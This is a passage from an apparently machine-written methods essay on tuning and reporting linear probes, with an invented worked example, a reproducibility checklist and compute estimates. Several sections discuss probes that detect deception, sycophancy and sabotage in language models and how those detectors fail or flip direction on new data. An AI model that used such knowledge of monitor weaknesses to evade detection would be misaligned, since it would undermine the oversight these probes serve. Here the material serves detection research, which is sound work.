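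In 4 of the 36 comparisons on token sequences, the constructed probe was more accurate than the trained one. The largest difference was for an LSTM that reverses sequences, where the trained probe identified the first token with 65.9% accuracy and the constructed probe with 75.6%. The constructed probe may have had more information, because the formula for LSTMs covers both the hidden state and the cell state (the network's two memory vectors), while Zhang and McCoy describe the trained probes as reading the hidden state. If both probes read the same activations, training missed a much better linear solution, since both probes are linear.

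### A complete table and an untested explanation

Bajwa and Poesio also published their code, random seeds and software versions. They varied the probe type and the token pooling, and used logistic regression as a second check on their choice of layer. They did not vary the penalty, learning rate or training length.

It is uncertain why Bajwa and Poesio's attention probe for high-stakes situations scored lower than the one in an earlier study by McKenzie and colleagues. On conversations that differed from the training data, their probe had an AUROC of 0.755, compared with about 0.96 in the earlier study. Bajwa and Poesio consider model size the most plausible reason, since they used a model with 8 billion parameters and the earlier study used one with 70 billion. But they also cite McKenzie and colleagues' comparison of model sizes, in which the same probe scored 0.887 with 8 billion parameters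 and 0.916 with 70 billion. If those figures apply to the same kind of test, model size accounts for about 0.03 of the 0.2 gap.

The rest of the gap could come from the training data, the tokens that the probe reads or the probe's settings. The probe had an AUROC of 0.996 on test data similar to its training data, so it was not obviously undertrained. But the penalty and the stopping point can affect how well a probe transfers to new data even when it scores near the maximum on familiar data. Retraining the probe with several settings would show how much of the gap the settings explain.

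Even a complete table can leave a setting ambiguous. When logistic regression uses λ = 10, the penalty could be added to either the sum of the losses or their average. The last-token probe for deception had about 490 training examples, and the one for sycophancy had 2,736. If the penalty is added to the sum, its weight relative to the average loss is $10/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, or about 0.020 for deception and 0.004 for sycophancy. If it is added to the average, its weight is 10 for both, which for deception is roughly 500 times as strong as with the sum. Readers can check the published code to find out which was used.

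### Four recipes for six image encoders

Reported settings are most useful to researchers who want to reproduce a score. In *Augmentations vs Algorithms*, Morningstar, Bijamov and colleagues (2024) studied why newer methods of pretraining image encoders without labels outperform older ones. They retrained encoders with six methods in one software framework and scored them with linear probes on ImageNet.

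A default probe recipe roughly reproduced the published scores of SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo v2. With the same recipe, SwAV and DINO scored significantly lower than published, and MoCo v3 also scored lower. Each of these three needed its own recipe. All the recipes used SGD with momentum, which adds part of the previous steps to each new one.

| Encoder | Learning rate | Batch size | Other differences from the default |
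|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, BYOL, MoCo v2 (default) | 1.2 | 1,024 | |
| SwAV | 0.3 | 256 | Different form of momentum; weight decay of 0.000001; 100 epochs instead of 90 |
| DINO | 0.003 | 1,024 | Probe reads the encoder's summary vector and features averaged over the image; 100 epochs |
| MoCo v3 | 12 | 1,024 | Different form of momentum |

The highest learning rate is 4,000 times the lowest. A higher learning rate and the other form of momentum appeared to solve the problem for MoCo v3. DINO's recipe also changed the probe's input features, so its improvement may not come from better training alone.

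SwAV's result is harder to explain. Researchers often scale the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, and by that rule a learning rate of 0.3 with batches of 256 is equivalent to 1.2 with batches of 1,024. The other changes look minor, but together they removed most of the shortfall, and Morningstar and colleagues write that the exact reason is unclear. A paper that reported only SwAV's learning rate might therefore have left out whatever made the difference.

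These recipes matter for the study's main conclusion that newer algorithms contributed less to progress than more varied alterations of the training images. Morningstar and colleagues attribute about 5 points of the gap between SimCLR and DINO to the alterations, 2.3 to larger models and 2.1 to algorithms. A probe recipe that lowered DINO's score by 2 points would have cancelled almost all of the algorithms' contribution. The paper does not report how large the shortfalls were under the default recipe, so we cannot tell whether using it would have changed the ranking. It could have, since DINO and MoCo v3 swapped places between recipes in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

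Matching a published score is also a limited test of a probe recipe. It shows that the new probe does about as well as the original developers' probe, but both may fall short of the best linear probe. A recipe that suits the published encoder may also work less well on a modified one. When Morningstar and colleagues added a momentum encoder (a slowly updated copy of the network) to SwAV's pretraining, accuracy fell from 74.6% to 60.9%. They suspect that better tuning could remove the drop. Most of the drop probably comes from pretraining, but retuning the probe would show whether the probe contributed.

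### Settings of the language models themselves

Similar problems affect language model comparisons that don't use probes. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared LSTMs with newer architectures after tuning each model's regularisation and learning settings. The LSTMs performed better, contrary to the published claims for the newer models. Melis and colleagues recommended that researchers say so when a model performs well only within a narrow range of settings.

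Ning, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effect of Hyperparameters in Language Modeling for Computational Linguistics*, replicated three studies of what language models learn about language. They varied the training settings within a practical range and found that modest changes could alter some conclusions about the models' linguistic abilities and even reverse model rankings. They recommend reporting how much performance varies across settings.

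Ning and colleagues varied the training of the language models, not of the probes, so their results are not evidence that probe settings have equally large effects. The results are still relevant to probing studies that compare types of model, because one badly trained model can be unrepresentative of its type, and tuning the probe cannot correct that.

### Possible reasons for missing tests

Researchers may tune a probe less carefully because they see it as a measuring instrument rather than the object of study. Two teams that wanted working detectors, CH-Wang and colleagues and Meyoyan and Del Corro, searched for good settings, which fits this explanation. Zhang and McCoy's paper fits it less well. They ran no automated search for their sentence probes, but they ran a random search for their sparse autoencoders, which are also instruments for studying activations, citing the autoencoders'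 known sensitivity to settings. A method's reputation for being sensitive may therefore affect how carefully researchers tune it more than its role in the study does.

Bajwa and Poesio state that they copied their logistic regression settings exactly from a deception study by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, which is the clearest evidence of inherited settings. Copying the settings removes one difference between the two studies. But the earlier study used a much larger model, and its penalty may not be the best one for a smaller model with different data.

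Library defaults are harder to assess, because researchers are unlikely to report a default they didn't notice. Some researchers probably use scikit-learn's default of C = 1 without considering other values, but this is an inference. The examples here show more care. CH-Wang and colleagues list two constants of the Adam optimiser even though they used the standard values, and Bajwa and Poesio raised scikit-learn's iteration limit from 100 to 1,000.

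In these examples, the appendices contain more precise information than the main text, which counts against the suggestion that details disappear because authors move them to appendices. Bajwa and Poesio's full table is in an appendix, while CH-Wang and colleagues give their ranges in the main text. But readers may miss important details that appear only in an appendix. Morningstar and colleagues mention in the main text that the probes needed different learning rates, weight decays, optimisers and numbers of epochs, but they explain only in the appendix that DINO's probe also uses different features.

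Authors may also avoid testing more probe settings because the results could force them to qualify their main claim, such as that one representation beats another. This is an inference from incentives. Authors also have some incentive to test more settings, since a result that holds across many of them is more convincing. Voita and Titov, for example, used ten probe settings to argue for description length.

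Limited compute is a weaker reason for not controlling settings carefully when training linear probes than when training language models. Melis and colleagues say that careful control of model settings is possible but takes a lot of compute. Lehmann and colleagues fitted a probe with L-BFGS in about a second, not counting the time needed to extract the activations.

### Reproducibility checklists

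Computational linguistics conferences introduced the NLP Reproducibility Checklist in 2020. Authors complete it when they submit a paper, as a reminder of what to report. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 anonymous responses to the checklist and found evidence that authors reported more about hyperparameters, validation performance, summary statistics and efficiency after its introduction.

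Submissions with more "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted, which suggests that reporting more details seldom hurts a paper's chances. It does not show that better reporting caused the acceptances, because careful researchers may both report more and write better papers. Only 46% of submissions claimed to make their code public, but reviewers rated the reproducibility of these submissions 8% higher than the rest, the largest difference for any item on the checklist. For probing studies, code can resolve ambiguities such as the meaning of λ.

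Magnusson and colleagues recommend letting authors submit code and appendices a week after the main deadline, so lack of time may be another reason for incomplete reporting. They also recommend a checklist for data collection. This could help probing studies that build their own datasets, because near-duplicates on both sides of a split can change a score.

The figures cover language processing submissions in general, so they don't show how often probing papers report an optimiser, search range, sample size or seed. They also rely on authors' own answers. An author who trains a language model and then probes it might answer a question about hyperparameters with only the language model in mind. This is a guess, but it would explain how a checklist could improve reporting in general without improving it for probes. Authors can also truthfully answer that they reported a learning rate even if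 they never tried another.

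## A procedure for comparing models and layers

A researcher can fill in a reporting checklist after the experiment, but most of the choices that protect a comparison have to come before it. This order works for linear probes on two models or on two layers of one model:

1. State the question. It may be how easily a probe learns the property from a few labels, or how accurately it can predict the property with plenty of them, and the two can have different answers.
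2. Choose the smallest difference that would matter and check that the test set is large enough to detect it, since a small test set can miss it or exaggerate it.
3. Split the data by group and use the same split for every model, so that near-duplicates never end up on both sides.
4. Standardise every feature with means and standard deviations from the training set only, so that large entries don't slow training and no information leaks from the test set.
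5. Use a solver that reaches the minimum, such as L-BFGS, and check that it did, because an unfinished probe partly measures how fast a representation trains.
6. Search for the penalty separately for each model, layer and training set size, trying equally many values each time, because one strength can suit one representation better than another.
7. Choose the layer on validation data, because the best of many test scores is usually too high.
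8. Repeat this at several training set sizes, because learning curves can cross.
9. Train the same kind of probe on random labels and on an untrained copy of each model, to see how much of the score needs neither the real labels nor a trained network.
10. Repeat over several splits, and over several seeds if the probe's training depends on them, because a single run is a single draw.
11. Compare the probes on the same test items with a paired test, which removes much of the noise from items that are hard for both.
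12. Vary the main settings in combination and count how often the ranking holds, because a significance test takes the settings as given.

### Validation data and baselines

Validation data can still lead to a poor choice of layer if they differ from the test data. Von Klinski and colleagues chose layers for most of their lie detectors with one general validation procedure. For two detectors on Llama-3.3-70B, it picked layers 4 and 5, where most test AUROCs were close to 0.5. They instead used role-play data to choose layers 22 and 36. The change raised one detector's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.86 on one test but lowered it from 0.52 to 0.17 on another, where the detector now separated the classes in the wrong direction. A comparison between models needs one rule for choosing layers, fixed before anyone sees the test results, and the paper should report any exception.

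Small training sets leave little data for validation. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared ordinary probes with probes on sparse autoencoder features across 113 datasets. They tried ten settings for each type of probe and chose the validation method by the number of examples: leave-two-out cross-validation for 4 to 12, six-fold cross-validation for up to 128, and a single 80/20 split above that. At the smallest sizes, most probe types had a perfect validation AUROC, so a tie-breaking rule decided which one they used. A neutral rule, such as taking the strongest penalty among the tied values, avoids favouring either of two tied models.

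Their study also shows that a comparison with equal numbers of trials is still unfair if one kind of probe can use more of the text. When both kinds used only the last token, the autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When the autoencoder probes could use each feature's highest value across all tokens, they won on 19.6% of the 60 datasets in that test. Adding an ordinary attention probe, which could also use all tokens, reduced this share.

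Two recent papers use the untrained baseline from step 9. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) includes a probe on a BERT model with random weights, which predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews with non-trivial accuracy. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) uses a randomly initialised model as the control for probes of text genre. It argues that better scores on the trained model would rule out spurious correlations, but a trained model may also represent spurious cues, such as formatting, more clearly than an untrained one. Baselines that use only word counts or text length can catch some of these cues.

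### Identical settings or separate tuning

Using identical settings for every model is simple and takes less computation. It also prevents researchers from tuning their favourite model more carefully than its rivals. But the same settings may suit one representation and not another.

A compromise is to apply the same rule to every model and let the resulting values differ. The probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of sabotage and deception, use six layers at the same fractions of each model's depth, from 0.3 to 0.9, so a deeper model gets no extra candidate layers. The researchers also divide each layer's activations by their typical length over 512 training examples. This removes differences in overall scale between models, but not those between entries of the same layer. The six linear probes share one stopping point, chosen by their average validation loss, so training could still end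 too early for a layer whose probe learns slowly.

Separate tuning gives each representation a better chance to reach its best score. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) compares four sizes of Gemma 3. For every model, dataset and layer, the researchers chose C from four values by three-fold cross-validation. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) describes a wider search on five models, over layers, four ways of pooling tokens and three values of C. The researchers kept related examples in the same fold and loaded every model at the same numerical precision.

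Probes on the five models had accuracies from 0.72 to 0.77 on a held-out test set of 152 code samples. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the differences are too small to rank the models. The test set is large enough to show that the probes beat the models' own yes-or-no answers, which were right about half the time.

The drawback of separate tuning is selection noise, because the setting with the highest validation score may not be the best one. For a choice between two settings, the expected loss is easy to bound. If the difference between their validation scores has normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and one setting is truly better by $\Delta$, choosing the higher score loses on average

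$$\Delta\,\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma) \le 0.17\,\sigma$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The loss stays small because the researcher rarely makes a large mistake, and small mistakes do little harm. Suppose exactly one of the two probes is right on 7% of items. With 2,000 validation items, $\sigma$ is 0.6 points and the expected loss is at most 0.1 points. With 100 items, it can reach 0.45 points. Searching more settings can increase the loss.

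Separate tuning and shared settings give nearly the same comparison if each model's validation score is almost flat over a range of penalties and the two ranges overlap. Any shared value in the overlap suits both models. If the ranges don't overlap, every shared value disadvantages at least one model. A plot of validation score against penalty, with one curve per model, shows which case applies. With more than a few hundred validation items, separate tuning is the better main analysis, and shared settings are a useful variation. With very few validation items, a shared rule may be safer.

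### An invented comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two models better represents whether a question rests on a false premise. The narrow model, N, has 24 layers and 1,024 entries per activation vector, and the wide model, W, has 32 layers and 4,096 entries. All numbers in this example are invented.

The dataset has 10,000 questions in 5,000 pairs, each consisting of a question and its paraphrase. The researcher keeps the pairs together and divides them into five equal parts. In each of five rotations, three parts (6,000 questions) are for training, one for validation and one for testing, so every question is in the test set once. Two questions are of interest:

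- With 6,000 training examples, which model allows a more accurate linear probe?
- With 200, which model is easier to learn from?

The penalty is essential here, because a linear probe on W can almost certainly separate all 6,000 training examples, whatever their labels.

With standardised features, separate penalties and the last token, probes trained on 6,000 questions reach 84.1% accuracy on N and 88.0% on W. Resampling the test pairs gives a 95% interval of 2.8 to 5.0 points for W's lead. Probes on untrained copies of the two models reach 66.1% and 66.8%, so width alone explains little of the lead. With 200 training questions, N leads W by 2.2 points (76.2% to 74.0%), with an interval of 0.9 to 3.5 points.

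Both differences are statistically significant. The researcher then repeats the comparison with every combination of three settings. The shared penalty is the one that gives the highest average validation accuracy across both models.

| Features | Penalty | Tokens | W minus N, 6,000 examples | W minus N, 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised | Separate | Last | +3.9 | −2.2 |
| Standardised | Separate | Mean | +3.1 | −0.9 |
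| Standardised | Shared | Last | +3.3 | −3.8 |
| Standardised | Shared | Mean | +2.6 | −2.4 |
| Raw | Separate | Last | +3.7 | +0.6 |
| Raw | Separate | Mean | +3.0 | +1.7 |
| Raw | Shared | Last | +1.9 | −1.1 |
| Raw | Shared | Mean | +1.5 | +0.5 |

With 6,000 examples, W is ahead in all eight rows. With 200, N is ahead in five and W in three.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, summarised a much larger grid with a flip rate, the probability that two randomly chosen combinations of settings lead to different conclusions. If $n_c$ of $N$ combinations lead to conclusion $c$, the flip rate is

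$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The flip rate is $1 - (5\times 4 + 3\times 2)/(8\times 7)$, or 54%, at 200 examples and zero at 6,000. Comparing only combinations that share a setting can show which setting causes the flips. At 200 examples, the flip rate falls to 25% for pairs with the same feature scaling, but it is 58% for pairs with the same penalty rule and also for pairs with the same tokens. Feature scaling therefore matters most in this grid.

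The author could justifiably report that, with 6,000 training questions, a linear probe was 3.9 points more accurate on W than on N (95% interval 2.8 to 5.0), and that W led by 1.5 to 3.9 points under all eight combinations of settings. The author could also report that, with 200 training questions, the order of the models depended on the probe settings, since N led in all four comparisons with standardised features but W led in three of four with raw features.

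Neither result shows that wide models in general represent false premises better, because the study has only one model of each width. A claim about W's best layer would also have to hold across the five rotations.

Counting rankings gives every combination of settings equal weight, so a researcher who considers raw features indefensible should exclude them before seeing any results. Excluding them afterwards would make an unstable conclusion look stable. Mahale registered the grid in advance and took every option from a published implementation. The study covered circuit discovery, the search for the small part of a network responsible for a behaviour, on one task in one small model. Two combinations of settings led to different statements about the circuit 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers.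 Fixing the evaluation metric lowered this rate of disagreement to 59%, while fixing the random seed hardly changed it.

More than half of Mahale's combinations produced no circuit, and this happened far more often with some metrics than with others. Probing researchers should likewise report how many probes failed to converge under each setting, because excluding failed probes can change which settings contribute most to the count.

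### Reproducing a published probe

Before training new probes, a researcher can check the code by reproducing a published result. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) did this in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, which studies Chinese language models that often give false answers about politically sensitive subjects. They first re-created a deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on Llama-3.3-70B. The probe was a logistic regression at layer 22, with a regularisation strength of 10 and activations normalised with statistics from the training data.

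The re-created probe had an AUROC of 0.963 on a set of role-playing responses, and it detected 86.7% of deceptive responses at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary ones. Both figures matched the original study. A match like this makes mistakes unlikely if they would change the score substantially, such as using the wrong layer or tokens, or swapping the labels. Mistakes that hardly affect the score are more likely to go unnoticed, and these may include defining the penalty differently.

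Casademunt and colleagues then trained probes on two Qwen3 models, which had AUROCs of 0.791 and 0.817 on the role-playing responses but only 0.606 and 0.527 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The successful reproduction makes a basic coding error an unlikely cause of the low scores, but it doesn't show that the settings suit Qwen3. The researchers tried ten wordings of the training instructions at every layer but kept the earlier study's regularisation strength of 10, and a different strength might have raised the scores.

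They also chose the wording and layer by performance on their evaluation datasets, so these AUROCs are probably somewhat too high. The probes had balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on truthful and untruthful responses) of 71% and 83% on responses to 90 questions about sensitive subjects. The researchers had held these questions back for testing, so these results are better evidence that the probes work on censored answers.

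### What to report and release

A short table is enough to record the settings of a comparison. The right-hand column uses the invented example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Accuracy of a linear probe with 6,000 examples; ease of learning with 200 |
| Representation | Model versions, all layers, last token, 16-bit precision |
| Data | 10,000 questions, 50% positive, in 5,000 pairs; five rotations with pairs kept together |
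| Scaling | Standardised with training-set statistics |
| Objective | Average cross-entropy plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, no penalty on the constant |
| Solver | L-BFGS; gradient tolerance, iteration limit and number of probes that did not converge |
| Search | Ten values of λ per model, layer and training size; range and chosen values |
| Selection | Highest validation accuracy; 240 combinations of layer and penalty for N, 320 for W |
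| Baselines | Random labels, untrained copies, question length |
| Uncertainty | Paired resampling of question pairs; scores for each rotation |
| Variations | Eight combinations; W ahead in 8 with 6,000 examples and in 3 with 200 |

Writing out the objective, as Wang and colleagues do, lets readers tell how strong the penalty is.

Researchers should also release the cached activations, the identifiers of the examples in each split, the code, and every probe's raw score on every test item. With the activations and splits, other people can train probes with different settings without running the language model. With the raw scores, they can run a paired test or change the metric without training any probes. The scores should cover all the settings in the grid, including those whose results conflict with the researchers' preferred conclusion.

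### Software and cost

Several public libraries implement parts of the procedure. *probekit* fits many L2-penalised logistic regressions at once with a Newton solver, which, like L-BFGS, needs no learning rate. It stores the normalisation statistics with each probe and can select the layer with the best validation accuracy. *SAE Probes Benchmark* packages the datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues' study with standard settings for normal, scarce and unbalanced data, and saves the results for each dataset in a separate file. *CCS-Lib*, described by Laurito et al. (2025), caches representations and can compare probes trained with and without labels. *Krnel-graph* records how each result was produced.

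*lmprobe* covers more of the steps. It can standardise features, choose the penalty by cross-validation, run baselines with shuffled labels or sentence length, and share cached activations online. However, its defaults differ from the settings recommended here. A default probe combines the middle third of the layers, uses ordinary logistic regression without a penalty search, and has no fixed seed. The documentation's example of a layer search also chooses the best layer using the test prompts, so a researcher who copies it should use validation prompts instead. Neither *lmprobe* nor *probekit* documents a routine for counting how often a ranking of two models holds across settings, so the researcher has to write one.

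Most research groups would have enough compute to run the invented comparison. N and W have 56 layers in total, so ten penalties and five rotations take 2,800 fits for each training set size. Learning curves with six sizes take 16,800 fits under the main settings. The other three combinations of scaling and tokens take another 16,800 at the two sizes of interest, and the shared penalty needs no new fits. Random labels and untrained copies at one size add 5,600, for a total of 39,200. At one second per fit, roughly what Lehmann and colleagues measured with L-BFGS on a graphics processor, this takes about 11 hours. Fits on W may take longer because its vectors are wide, but fits with few examples should be faster.

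The activations for both ways of pooling tokens take up about 6 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and the activations of the untrained copies take up another 3. If the researcher instead used six layers per model at fixed depths, as in *Telling FIBS*, the number of fits would fall to 8,400, which would take a little over two hours at the same speed.
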